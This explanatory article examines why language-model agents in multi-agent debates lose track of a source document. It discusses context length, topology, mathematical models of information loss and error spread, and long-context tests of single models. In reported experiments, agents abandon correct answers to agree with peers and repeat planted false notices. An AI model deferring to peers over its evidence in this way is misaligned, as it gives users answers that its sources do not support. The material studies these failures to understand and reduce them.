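# Why language models lose track of the source material as multi-agent conversations grow

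## How agents share a conversation, and three ways the source can be lost

Multi-agent language-model systems are groups of AI programs that work on one task by writing messages to each other. Developers use them to answer questions, audit code, assess medical cases and judge translations, hoping that several programs will catch errors that one would miss. Many of these tasks concern a specific source, such as a contract, a piece of code or a patient's file. As the discussion goes on, each program reads more of the others' text, and its answers may come to depend more on the conversation than on the source. Researchers have named parts of this problem. In *Stay Focused*, Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025) call a fall in answer quality over the rounds of a debate "problem drift", and in *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the gradual loss of source facts from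 what the programs write "factual attrition".

### Agents, tokens and the context window

A large language model writes text one token at a time, basing each token on the text before it. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives an average of about four characters of English per token, or roughly 75 words per 100 tokens. The context window is all the text the model can use when it writes a response, including the response itself. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, most of the company's current models have windows of a million tokens, or about 750,000 words.

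An agent is a language model together with the software around it. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) say that agents add planning behavior, tool use, and memory that lasts across interactions to a plain model. In debate experiments these additions are often modest, and three "agents" may be one model given three role descriptions.

The memory matters most here because the model retains nothing of a conversation between calls. At every turn, the software assembles a new input, typically from the instructions, the source, and some or all of the transcript (the messages the agents have exchanged so far). If the software leaves something out, the agent can access it only with a tool that retrieves it.

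### How a debate runs

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, describe a procedure that much later work has copied. Each agent first answers the question on its own. The software then joins the other agents' answers, adds them to each agent's context and asks for an updated response. This repeats for a fixed number of rounds or until the agents agree. Du and colleagues mostly ran three agents for two rounds, using a ChatGPT model of the time. On arithmetic problems, the debating group was right 81.8% of the time, compared with 67.0% for a single agent and 69.0% for a simple vote among agents that never saw each other's answers.

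In one of their examples, two agents count the gems in a treasure chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent correctly answers 595, and the other answers 225. After reading its peer's solution, the mistaken agent corrects the number of rubies but miscounts the emeralds and answers 560. A round later, it writes that it agrees with the other agent and gives 595. The debate has worked as intended, but the last message contains no new arithmetic, only a reference to the peer's result, so the agent could have used the same sentence to adopt a wrong total.

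The group still needs a rule for settling on one answer. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, finds three main ones: a majority vote, a judge who reads the debate and decides, and consensus, where discussion continues until nobody objects. Definitions of consensus vary, and some of the consensus rules that Kaesberg and colleagues tested need only half or two thirds of the agents to agree.

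*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) examines 151 debate designs from 141 studies. In 86.1% of them, agents receive each other's messages word for word. In 94.7%, their memory covers only the current debate, usually because the software pastes earlier arguments into the prompt. Only 6.0% let agents consult outside documents or databases during the debate. The transcript therefore grows by default, but agents can look at the evidence again only if a designer adds a way to do so.

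Debate protocols differ in whether they repeat the task each round. *L-MAD* (2026), a study of debate in legal reasoning, describes a typical protocol in which every agent receives the original question in each round, along with its peers' latest replies. Du and colleagues' follow-up prompt contains the peers' solutions and a request for an update, but not the original problem.

### Who reads whose messages

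The pattern of who reads whose messages is the system's topology. Researchers draw it as a directed graph in which each agent is a point and an arrow runs from each agent to every agent that receives its output. In a chain, each agent reads only its predecessor. In a star, one central agent exchanges messages with all the others, which do not read each other directly. In a fully connected group, every agent reads every other agent. Ten agents need 9 arrows for a chain, 18 for a two-way star and 90 for full connection. Motger and colleagues count 72.2% of debate designs as fully connected, a figure that includes two-agent debates.

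Each layout can lose the source in a different way. If only the first agent in a chain has the document, every later agent depends on a retelling. In a star, the outer agents depend on what the central agent passes along. In a fully connected layout, every agent can see every message, but each agent's context fills fastest.

The names for these structures don't reliably indicate what agents can see. In *COOP²* (2026), agents in a "chain" speak in order, and each one sees all earlier messages. Microsoft describes the group chat in its Agent Framework as a star because a central orchestrator picks the next speaker, but the orchestrator also broadcasts every reply, so all agents have the full history. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) repeats a common division into layered, centralized, decentralized and shared-message-pool structures. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer the most practical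 definition in *From Spark to Fire*, where they draw an arrow between two agents only when one agent's output enters the other's context.

### A worked example

Suppose three agents discuss a document of 4,000 tokens, about 3,000 words. Each writes 400 tokens per round, and the discussion lasts seven rounds. Every round adds 1,200 tokens, so if the software keeps the whole transcript, and if one ignores the instructions, the document's share of the context after *r* rounds is

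4,000 / (4,000 + 1,200*r*).

The document makes up 77% of the transcript after one round, 53% after three and 45% after four. After the seventh round, the transcript is 8,400 tokens long and the document's share is about 32%. With ten agents instead of three, the share at that point would be 12.5%.

If agents see only the previous round, the transcript in view never exceeds 1,200 tokens and the document stays at about 77%. Real experiments use such limits. Becker and colleagues ran three agents for seven turns. Under their voting rule, the agents saw one previous turn and the solution the group had last voted for. Kaesberg and colleagues allowed at most two turns to keep the context short.

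These percentages measure how much text there is, not how well a model uses it. A model may find the sentence it needs when the document fills a third of its context and miss it when the document fills three quarters. The whole discussion is 12,400 tokens, little more than 1% of a million-token window, so nothing has been dropped for lack of room. Becker and colleagues observed problem drift even when agents could see only one earlier turn, so a growing transcript cannot be its only cause.

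### Absent, neglected or overridden

An agent's answer can stop reflecting the source for three different reasons, and discussions of the problem often conflate them.

The source may be absent from the context. When the context window is large, the surrounding software is usually the cause. Anthropic's API rejects an input that is too long for the window, but chat applications can drop the oldest messages first, and Microsoft's *autogen_core.model_context* documents a component that shows an agent only the last *n* messages. If the document arrives as an ordinary opening message, three agents reply in each round, and *n* is six, the document is no longer in the agents' context by the start of the third round.

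OpenAI's *Context Engineering* (2025) gives a small example of the same effect. A customer reports a blinking red light on a laptop, then mentions that the laptop is an overheating MacBook Pro. The software keeps only the last three user turns, so a few messages later the stored history begins with "Firmware v1.0.3; still failing," and no longer includes the light or the laptop model. Replacing old messages with a summary (compaction) can have a similar result, since the summary may omit or distort a detail. The remedy for a missing source is to supply it again, either by keeping it permanently in the context or by letting agents retrieve it.

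A model can also make poor use of a source that is fully present in its context. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the number of tokens grows, an effect known as context rot. Performance can also depend on where in the context the relevant passage sits (position bias). A larger window doesn't help, because the text already fits. It might help to shorten the transcript, arrange the context better, or require the agent to find and quote the relevant passage before it answers.

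Finally, an agent may read the source correctly and then be overridden by its peers. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, ran two-round debates on short exam-style questions and found that agents frequently switched from correct answers to incorrect ones after reading their peers' responses. For three copies of the small model Mistral-7B, accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from 33.6% for a vote on the initial answers to 24.4% after debate. Absence cannot explain this because the question was in the prompt every time, and neglect is an unlikely explanation because there was so little text. The effect depends on the model, however. Three copies of GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, scored about the same before and after debate (81.4% and 82.2%).

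Showing the document again may do little for an agent that has already read it and then deferred to its peers. Remedies that reduce peer influence are more promising. Designers can collect independent answers before any discussion, hide the other agents' conclusions, or require an agent that changes its answer to cite a passage in the source.

Some remedies act on several causes at once, which makes their results hard to interpret. In the worked example, showing agents only the latest round raises the document's share of the final context from 32% to 77%, but it also removes six sevenths of the peers' messages. If the answers improved, the agents might be using the document better, or they might be under less pressure to agree.

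### Why the final answer is not enough

Most evaluations score the group's final answer against a reference answer. Suppose a contract has a notice period of 60 days and the group answers 30. The clause may have dropped out of the agents' contexts, it may have been present but overlooked, or one agent may have read it correctly and then deferred to two others. The score is zero in all three cases.

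Correct answers are just as hard to interpret, because an agent may know a fact from training, guess it from four options or copy it from another agent. A majority vote also hides individual failures, since two agents that kept track of the source will outvote a third that lost it. Becker and colleagues score every round, which shows when the answers got worse but not why, so they used human reviewers to identify the causes.

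The score can also change for reasons unrelated to the source. Kaesberg and colleagues tested small Llama agents on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which a supplied passage may or may not contain the answer. The agents' F1 score, which measures overlap with the reference answer, averaged 56.7 under three voting rules and 43.6 under three consensus rules. The passages and the model were the same throughout, and only the decision rule and the resulting length of discussion differed.

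Xie and colleagues distinguish factuality errors from faithfulness errors. A factuality error is a claim that contradicts the truth as the task defines it, for instance in a reference answer or a verified tool output. A faithfulness error is a claim that the evidence given to the agent contradicts or fails to support. Suppose an old report gives a town's population as 12,000, and the true figure is now 14,000. If an agent is asked what figure the report gives and answers 14,000, it makes a faithfulness error, even though 14,000 is the town's true population. An agent that gives 12,000 as the current population is faithful to the report but factually wrong.

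In Xie and colleagues' definition, evidence includes messages from other agents as well as documents. Read literally, this means that an agent repeating something another agent made up has support for it, even if the document contains nothing of the kind. The definition is reasonable for tracing how errors spread, but it would miss much of the problem discussed here. Grounding, the degree to which the source supports a statement, therefore has to be judged against the source alone.

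### How studies separate the causes

Researchers separate the causes by holding some of them fixed. *Debate or Vote* (2025) compares a vote on the agents' first answers with a vote after debate, which isolates the effect of communication as a whole. Tests of a single model on long inputs involve no other agents, so any decline must come from the length or arrangement of the text. Experiments with planted answers keep the source in view and vary the answers other agents appear to give. Relay experiments, in which each agent works from the previous agent's output, measure what information is lost in retelling.

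Other methods examine the process itself. Researchers can measure attention, the computation by which a model weights earlier tokens, to see how much weight the source receives, although weight is not the same as influence on the answer. Wan and colleagues break background material into short checkable statements, distribute them among agents and record which ones still appear after each round. This reveals losses that a final score would miss, though an agent may stop mentioning a fact it can still access. Records of failed discussions show what goes wrong in realistic work, but usually without a controlled comparison. Researchers also use mathematical models to calculate how much loss would follow from stated assumptions.

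Testing a remedy can also help show how the source was lost. If the answers recover once the source is put back in the context, it was probably missing or neglected. If they recover only when the other agents' conclusions are hidden, those conclusions were more likely overriding the source.

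## Mathematical models of information loss and spreading error

Researchers have adapted mathematical models from information theory, epidemiology and the study of human opinion to conversations between language-model agents. These models leave out most of what a language model does, but they are useful because each one isolates a possible cause of information loss or spreading error. Researchers can then calculate the effect of that cause alone and see which of the mathematical model's assumptions real agents break.

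### Losses along a chain of messages

Mutual information, written *I*, measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If a contract's notice period is equally likely to be 30 or 60 days, a message that states the period correctly carries one bit about it, and a message that omits it carries none.

Suppose one agent reads a document *D* and writes a message *M*₁, a second agent reads only *M*₁ and writes *M*₂, and so on. The data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, then guarantees that

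*I*(*D*; *M*₁) ≥ *I*(*D*; *M*₂) ≥ *I*(*D*; *M*₃) ≥ …

Later agents can rephrase or shorten what they receive, but they cannot recover a clause that an earlier message left out, except by guessing.

The theorem rules out gains, but calculating the rate of loss requires further assumptions. If each handoff keeps a given fact with probability 0.9, independently of the other handoffs, and a lost fact never returns, the fact survives five handoffs with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. About 12 of 20 facts in the document would then remain.

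Silent changes do more damage than omissions because a reader can see that a fact is missing and look it up, but cannot tell which figures an agent has changed. Suppose each agent always passes on a contract's notice period but swaps 30 and 60 days one time in ten. After five handoffs, the figure is right 66% of the time because some swaps cancel out, but the final message carries only 0.08 bits of information about the original figure. If agents instead omit the figure one time in ten, the message carries 0.59 bits.

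Real agents probably don't lose facts at a constant rate. A fact that one agent judged important enough to keep is likely to seem important to the next agent too, so losses may be heaviest at the first handoff and fall mainly on qualifications and minor details.

### When agents can still see the source

The inequality holds only if each message depends on the document solely through the message before it. An agent that can also read the document breaks this assumption, and its message may contain more information about the document than the message it received.

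*The Reasoning Trap* (2026) models the rounds of a debate as a chain that starts from the evidence, and concludes that information about the evidence cannot increase from one round to the next. It also shows that this limit no longer applies when a new contribution has direct access to the evidence. The old outputs and the new contribution together then carry at least as much information as the old outputs alone, and more if the new contribution contains something they lacked.

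The pessimistic half of this result does not apply to debates that repeat the source in every prompt. In the formal definition in *Debate or Vote*, for instance, each new answer depends on the original question as well as on the peers' previous answers. *The Reasoning Trap* also makes the overly general claim that information must fall whenever a vote or summary maps different outputs to the same result. A summary that drops only greetings and repetition loses no information about the evidence.

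The chain also breaks when agents can read the whole transcript. If a fifth agent can read all four earlier messages, a fact from the first message remains available even if the three agents in between ignored it. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) bounds how much information the outputs can jointly add about the correct answer in this case. The total is the sum of what each output adds beyond everything before it, and it cannot exceed the uncertainty about the answer that remains after reading the question. Redundant messages therefore lengthen the transcript without increasing the total.

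All of these results concern what a perfect reader could extract. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) uses the inequality to argue that one agent with the full context can always match a group working from messages derived from that context, because the single agent could write the same messages itself and apply the same decision rule. *PACE* (2026) limits this kind of argument to cases where both systems have the same total budget of reasoning tokens and the single agent does not reason worse as its context grows. Context rot violates the second condition, so a short message can help a real agent even though it contains less information than the document.

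### What a message costs

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, turn the inequality into a measure of cost. They model a multi-agent system as a network without loops. All agents draw on shared evidence *B*, and the last agent must choose an answer from whatever text *M* reaches it. Let *Y* be the correct answer. If a scoring rule penalizes the last agent by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to *Y*, the lowest average penalty it can achieve exceeds the lowest penalty for an agent that reads *B* directly by

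*I*(*Y*; *B* | *M*).

The loss at a handoff is the information about the answer that someone who has read the message could still gain from the evidence. Along a chain, these losses add up. If each handoff keeps a fact with probability 0.9 and the fact alone settles a one-bit question, the losses over five handoffs are 0.10, 0.09, 0.08, 0.07 and 0.07 bits, for a total of 0.41.

Planners, critics and reviewers that all work from the same evidence therefore cannot beat an ideal agent that reads it directly. New evidence can help, however. When Ao and colleagues asked a model about 200 fictional entities, a lookup tool raised its accuracy from 24.3% to 82.7%. On exam questions that the model could mostly answer already, an agent with access to Wikipedia did no better than one without it (87.2% against 90.7%). When the researchers passed the exam questions through a five-stage relay whose later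 agents never saw the original, accuracy fell to 22.5%, about the level of guessing.

The theorem compares a group with an ideal reader, but real agents are not ideal readers. A critic who adds no evidence can still help by noticing a clause that the first agent overlooked. The theorem therefore applies better when the source is missing from an agent's context than when the agent has the source but neglects it.

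Ao and colleagues also analyze agents that can return to the source but incur a penalty for doing so. The best summary for these agents can differ from the best one for agents that can't look back. In one of their problems, with illustrative numbers, a record lists whether each of ten ordinary resources is available and gives the location of one backup among 1,024 possible places. An agent's report has room for ten bits, enough for either the ten availabilities or the location. Most later requests concern the ordinary resources, so the availabilities make the better report if nobody can consult the record again. If agents can consult it, the location can be the better report, because it leaves at most one check for any request, while a report of the availabilities may leave up to 1,023 checks for a request about the backup.

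### How a false claim spreads

Xie and colleagues model the opposite process, in which a false claim spreads from agent to agent like an infection. Let *s*ᵢ(*t*) be the probability that agent *i* asserts or relies on the claim in round *t*. The transmission rate β is the probability that, in one round, an agent holding the claim passes it to an agent that reads its messages. The decay rate δ is the probability that an agent drops the claim by forgetting it, correcting itself or checking it.

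In a given round, peer *j* fails to pass the claim to agent *i* with probability 1 − β*s*ⱼ(*t*). If the peers act independently, the probability that all of them fail is the product of these terms, so the probability that at least one succeeds is

*f*ᵢ(*t*) = 1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β*s*ⱼ(*t*)),

where *j* runs over the agents that *i* reads. With β = 0.37, an agent that reads one convinced peer adopts the claim with probability 0.37, and an agent that reads two adopts it with probability 0.60. An agent holds the claim in the next round if it already held it and kept it, or if it lacked it and has now adopted it:

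*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − δ)*s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*))*f*ᵢ(*t*).

While all the probabilities are small, their products are negligible, and *f*ᵢ is roughly β times the sum of the peers' probabilities. Let *A* be the adjacency matrix, which has a 1 in row *i* and column *j* if agent *i* reads agent *j*, and a 0 otherwise. The whole group then follows

***s***(*t* + 1) ≈ (1 − δ)***s***(*t*) + β*A****s***(*t*).

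The long-run growth factor of this system is 1 − δ + βρ(*A*), where the spectral radius ρ(*A*) is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of *A*. The claim spreads if this factor exceeds 1, or equivalently if βρ(*A*) > δ.

In a fully connected group of three, each agent reads two others and ρ(*A*) = 2. With β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025, the growth factor is about 1.7, so a 1% chance that each agent holds the claim grows to 1.7%, 2.9% and 4.9% over three rounds. To stop this growth, agents would have to drop the claim with a probability above βρ(*A*) = 0.74 per round. With five agents and the same β, this threshold rises to 1.48, which no probability can reach, so only weaker transmission or fewer connections could stop the spread.

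Xie and colleagues estimated these rates from groups of five agents that talked for five rounds, with 20 trials per layout. They gave one agent a random codeword and counted an agent as infected once its output contained the exact codeword.

| Layout | β | δ | ρ(*A*) | Final share of agents infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way star | 0.67 | 0 | 2 | 100% |
| Fully connected | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 98% |
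| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92% |

The estimates follow the observed curves closely, but this is a weak test because two adjustable rates were fitted to only four data points for each layout. The fit also starts every agent at the same average probability, although only one agent received the codeword. A codeword has no meaning that an agent could check or doubt, so β measures how readily agents repeat text rather than how readily they believe a false claim.

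Another difficulty is that β ranges from 0.37 to 0.92 across the layouts in the table. If it described the agents alone, it should be about the same in every layout. Perhaps an agent that reads four peers gives each of them less weight. Whatever the reason, a rate estimated with five agents may not hold for three.

### The one-way chain

The criterion fails for a one-way chain. Each multiplication by *A* moves the claim one place down the chain, and after five multiplications the result is zero, so the spectral radius is zero. The condition for spread becomes 0 > δ, which is never true, yet 92% of the agents in the chain ended up repeating the codeword.

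The spectral radius measures growth that feeds on itself through loops, and a one-way chain has none. An error can still pass through every agent once. The probability that it reaches the fifth agent without delay is 0.92⁴, or 0.72, calculated in the same way as the probability that a true fact survives. The full equations handle this case well. If the first agent holds the claim with probability 1, the fitted rates give an average adoption of 93% after four rounds.

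Xie and colleagues define their chain as one-way and observe that errors move along it step by step, but they report threshold margins only for a star and a fully connected group. They also describe the criterion as a heuristic rather than a calibrated predictor of risk. A low value is therefore not good evidence that a chain is safe from spreading errors.

Real agents break other assumptions of the mathematical model. Copies of the same language model tend to accept the same claims, so their influence isn't independent. Connections also transmit errors at different rates. Xie and colleagues planted an outdated notice in a star network built with LangGraph. It spread to every agent when they gave it to the supervisor, but to only 9.7% when they gave it to a worker. If every connection had the same transmission rate, a supervisor that reads its workers' messages should soon have adopted the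 notice and broadcast it.

The source appears only in δ, which covers every reason an agent might drop a claim, including checking the document and forgetting. The model can show why it might help to check messages, which would lower β, or to hide them from later agents, which would remove arrows from *A*, but it cannot show whether an agent dropped a claim because it read the source.

### Why debate may leave the average belief unchanged

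A model that tracks one false claim cannot show whether correct answers spread just as well. *Debate or Vote* models both right and wrong answers and applies the same rules to each. It represents an agent's belief as weights on a fixed list of possible answers. For example, an agent with weight 3 on the right answer, 2 on a wrong one and no weight on any others answers correctly with probability 0.6. After each round, the agent adds one unit of weight to an answer for each time it saw that answer, counting its own response.

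Suppose three agents with these weights all read each other. On average, 1.8 of their three answers are correct, so the expected belief in the right answer after one round is

(3 + 1.8) / (5 + 3) = 0.6.

The average belief stays the same, although it changes in individual debates. If all three agents are right (22% of the time), the belief rises to 0.75. If all three are wrong (6% of the time), it falls to 0.375. The belief is therefore a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its present value. In this model, debate makes agents more confident in one answer or another without making them more accurate.

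The proof requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads, itself included. Identical, fully connected agents always meet this condition because they start with the same weights and see the same answers, but agents in a ring may not. Suppose four agents in a ring each start with equal weights on a right and a wrong answer, and only one answers correctly. The three agents that see the correct answer end the round with a belief of 0.4 in it. The agent opposite ends with a belief of 0.2, which is expected to rise in the next round because both its neighbors are at 0.4.

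*Debate or Vote* tests the prediction by measuring the average accuracy of five fully connected agents over five rounds. With the small model Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy stayed near 80% on medical exam questions and near 79% on a sentence-completion test, but fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic. Random changes in answers should largely cancel out across many questions, so a steady decline of this size suggests that debate was leading agents away from correct answers.

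The measurements also begin only after the agents have first read each other's answers. On arithmetic, average accuracy was 54.0% in the first of the five rounds, compared with 81.4% for an agent working alone. If the agents' initial answers were about as accurate as the lone agent's, the largest loss came in the first exchange, before the nearly flat part of the curve.

Several of the model's assumptions could explain such departures. Its agents count answers, whereas real agents read arguments, and one side's arguments can be more persuasive. The model's agents also treat each answer as new evidence, even when it comes from a copy of the same language model repeating a peer. The question affects only their starting weights, so they never look at it again.

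Other researchers have relaxed these assumptions. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that the expected belief in the right answer rises if agents weight answers by confidence and confidence tends to accompany correctness. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds an agent's private critique of the discussion, which raises or lowers the agent's belief in the right answer depending on whether the critique favors it. An agent could produce a useful critique by rereading the source, while a misleading critique would cause a decline like the one in formal logic.

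The result also requires a fixed list of answers. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) points out that open-ended writing has no such list and that its quality varies continuously, so the theorem gives no reason to expect debate to leave quality unchanged.

### Beliefs that leave their starting range

In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) also give agents a judgment of their own, but they start from models of human opinion. In the simplest of these, the DeGroot model, each person moves part of the way toward the average of their neighbors' opinions. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, each person is also pulled back toward their own initial opinion. In both models, opinions always stay within the range in which they started. If three agents initially assign probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 to a diagnosis, no later value can exceed 0.7.

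Language-model agents did exceed it. In one run on a case of COVID, the probability of the correct diagnosis climbed from 0.60 to 0.93, higher than any agent's initial estimate. To explain this, Pokharel and Dantu add a hidden anchor, a fixed set of probabilities toward which an agent keeps moving regardless of what its neighbors write. For an agent with one neighbor, the update is

new belief = *x* + *c*(*y* − *x*) + *h*(*b* − *x*),

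where *x* is the agent's current belief, *y* its neighbor's belief and *b* the anchor. The numbers *c* and *h* set the strength of the two pulls. Suppose both agents start at 0.60 and both have an anchor of 0.95. With *h* = 0.34, close to the average that Pokharel and Dantu estimated, the belief rises to 0.72 after one round and 0.91 after five, although the agents agreed from the start.

Pokharel and Dantu inferred the anchor, which is not directly observed, from how beliefs changed between rounds. Treating the product *hb* as a single unknown makes the equation linear, so they could fit it to those changes using least squares. Dividing the fitted product by *h* gives the anchor, but this division is unreliable when *h* is close to zero.

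The data came from three models diagnosing ten cases, with three runs per case. Three agents in a ring ranked their top five diseases from a list of 42 and gave each a probability. In each of five further rounds, every agent saw the original question, its own last answer and its neighbor's last answer. For each case, the researchers fitted the equation to two runs and used it to predict the belief changes in the third. They scored the predictions with *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average change, and negative for anything worse.

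For Llama-3.1-70B, the anchor model scored 0.44, compared with about 0.05 for the DeGroot and Friedkin–Johnsen models. For Qwen3-32B it scored 0.08, slightly below DeGroot and Friedkin–Johnsen, and for gpt-oss-20b it scored −0.94. Llama's beliefs also rose more than 0.10 above their starting range in 77% of runs, compared with 23% for Qwen and 27% for gpt-oss. The evidence for a hidden anchor therefore comes from one model and one task, as Pokharel and Dantu acknowledge. Even for Llama, the uncertainty interval for the strength of an individual agent's anchor included zero 46% of the time.

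An anchor is only one possible reason for agents to leave the starting range. In the weighted-answer model of *Debate or Vote*, three agents that all start at 0.6 can reach 0.75 because they happen to agree. Real agents may also report more confidence whenever a peer shares their view. The anchor model also assumes that the anchor and both pulls stay constant throughout the discussion, and that the probabilities agents write down are their actual beliefs.

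Pokharel and Dantu interpret the anchor as a belief acquired in training. But the agents received the original question again in every round, so the same steady pull could come from rereading the symptoms. In that case, the agents would be holding on to the source rather than overriding it with prior assumptions. Accuracy doesn't show which explanation is right, although Llama's groups reached the correct diagnosis in only 43% of runs, compared with 57% for each of the other models. A more direct test would be to remove the symptoms from the later prompts and see whether the pull remains.

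## Tests of one model with long inputs and long conversations

Some of the loss may occur even without other agents. Researchers measure this by giving one model a long input or having it talk at length with a single user.

### Where the relevant passage sits

The best-known result of this kind is the U-shaped curve in *Lost in the Middle* (Liu and colleagues, 2023). Liu and colleagues gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. Models answered best when it was near the beginning or the end, and worst when it was in the middle. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a middle position lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

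Li and colleagues repeated the test with eight newer models. Each question came with 20 documents, and the one with the answer was placed first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth or last. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest of the eight. Most models still did better when the answer was at either end than when it was in the middle. But with 500 questions at each position, 2.1 points is about ten questions. The best and worst of five scores would usually differ a little even if position had no effect.

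The models gave these answers without extended reasoning. When Li and colleagues switched on the "thinking" mode of two DeepSeek models, accuracy became more even across positions, and they conclude that thinking models are almost immune to position bias. Two models from one developer are a narrow basis for that conclusion. They also examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with thinking than without. Without thinking, the model had failed to reconcile conflicting documents in 25 of them and had missed the most relevant document in 18. They found no clear reason for the other 22.

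A model can have a small gap in this test and still have position bias. GPT-5.2's accuracy on multiple-choice questions varied by 3.6 points in English and 20.8 points in Chinese, depending on which letter marked the correct option.

Twenty passages also probably come to only a few thousand tokens, while an agent that works for hours can accumulate hundreds of thousands. In many transcripts the source comes first, which is one of the better positions on the U-shaped curve. The weaker middle positions are more likely to hold a correction that an agent made in round three, or a page that it retrieved halfway through the discussion.

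### Length on its own

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to separate the effect of length from the difficulty of finding the relevant text. They took short problems and inserted irrelevant text between the facts and the question. The problems included school arithmetic, exam questions, coding, and adding three numbers from a list of 50. To check that a model could find the facts, they asked it to recite them and counted any difference from the original as a failure. Llama-3.1-8B recited the material perfectly for 970 of 1,000 exam questions lengthened to 30,000 tokens with essays, yet its accuracy on these questions was 24.2% lower than on the short versions.

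The essays might have distracted the model, so the researchers replaced them with blank space. They then masked the filler so that the model couldn't attend to it, leaving the distance between the facts and the question as the only difference from the short version. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's accuracy fell from 97% to 47% on the additions and from 86.1% to 66.5% on school arithmetic. Accuracy also fell by up to 20 points when the blank space came before the facts, leaving them right next to the question, so distance can't be the whole explanation either.

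The model recited the facts in one run and solved the problem in another, so the recitation test shows that it can retrieve the facts when asked, but not that it did so while solving the problem. The masked test is stronger evidence because the model had nothing else to attend to.

The larger commercial models lost less accuracy than the study's two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school arithmetic, 1 point on exam questions and nothing on the additions, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on school arithmetic. The results for Claude are hard to interpret because its exam accuracy fell by 67.6 points, far more than on any other task, and the published figures for two of its tasks are identical, which suggests a copying error. Du, Tian and colleagues did not run the recitation test on the commercial models, which sometimes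 refused to recite long material.

The losses of small models matter because many debate experiments use them. With 7,500 masked tokens, Llama lost 35 points on the additions and 3.3 points on school arithmetic. The seven-round discussion in the worked example produces a longer transcript, at 8,400 tokens. A researcher who runs such a debate with a small model therefore can't assume that the agents use the source as well in the last round as in the first, regardless of what the other agents write.

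### Longer inputs, shorter reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and other text in the context can shorten that working. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) tested five such models on difficult math and science problems in several settings. These included the problem alone, the problem after a long extract from Shakespeare's plays, and the problem as the second in a conversation that began with an unrelated one. The models nearly always wrote less working when other text came first, and their accuracy usually fell.

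gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, lost the most accuracy. After the Shakespeare extract, its average working on the science questions shrank from 10,762 tokens to 3,711, and its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 57.6%. But accuracy does not always fall much when working shrinks. Gemini 3 Flash cut its working on the same questions by 74% when an unrelated problem came first, and its accuracy fell only from 89.6% to 88.7%.

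The models seem to shorten their reasoning mainly by checking their answers less. With the Shakespeare extract in the prompt, Qwen3-32B reached its first candidate answer only 12.4% sooner, but its reasoning after that point was 36.1% shorter. Rodionov and colleagues then took nearly complete reasoning traces from this model, removed the last 64 tokens and had the model generate the next 64 again, with different amounts of irrelevant text at the start of the prompt. The model ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens 21% of the time with no irrelevant text and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of it. The reasoning up to the cut was the same in both cases, so the irrelevant text must have made the model quicker to stop.

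This could be one way agents come to neglect a source that is still in their context. An agent that has misread a clause is most likely to notice when it checks its answer against the document, and models appear to check less when the context is long. The connection is an inference, since these problems had no separate source document to reread.

### Text that resembles the answer

Tests that pad the input with essays or blank space don't resemble a discussion much, because most messages in a discussion concern the question at hand. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) is closer to a discussion because some of the added text resembles the right answer. Chroma sells retrieval software, which finds short relevant passages for a model to read, so it benefits commercially from evidence that models handle long inputs badly. However, it has published its code, and it tested 18 models from several developers.

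In the basic test, Chroma hid one sentence in a large collection of essays or research papers and asked models about it. Accuracy fell as the inputs grew, but the sentence's position made no notable difference. Accuracy fell more steeply when the sentence and the question were less similar in meaning, which Chroma measured by comparing numerical representations of the two. Models did well on these less similar pairs when the input was short, so the questions were not too hard in themselves.

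Chroma then added distractors, sentences on the same topic that don't answer the question. For example, if the question was about the best writing advice from a college classmate, a distractor gave the best writing advice from a college professor. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the loss grew with the length of the input. Claude models tended to reply that they could not find an answer, while GPT models more often confidently gave a wrong one.

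Agents can easily produce distractors of this kind when they discuss a document. One might quote the notice period for suppliers when the question is about customers, and another might repeat the right clause with the wrong number. Each message adds a statement that later agents must distinguish from the original.

Unexpectedly, all 18 models did better when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text than when it left the essays and papers intact. Chroma offers no firm explanation. If the same is true of conversations, models would do worse when the surrounding text is a coherent discussion than when it is random sentences of the same length.

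Chroma's most realistic test used chat histories averaging about 113,000 tokens. Models answered questions about these histories much better when given only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens, and the gap remained when they could reason at length. However, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the short version also spares the model from having to find the evidence.

### Inputs of up to a million tokens

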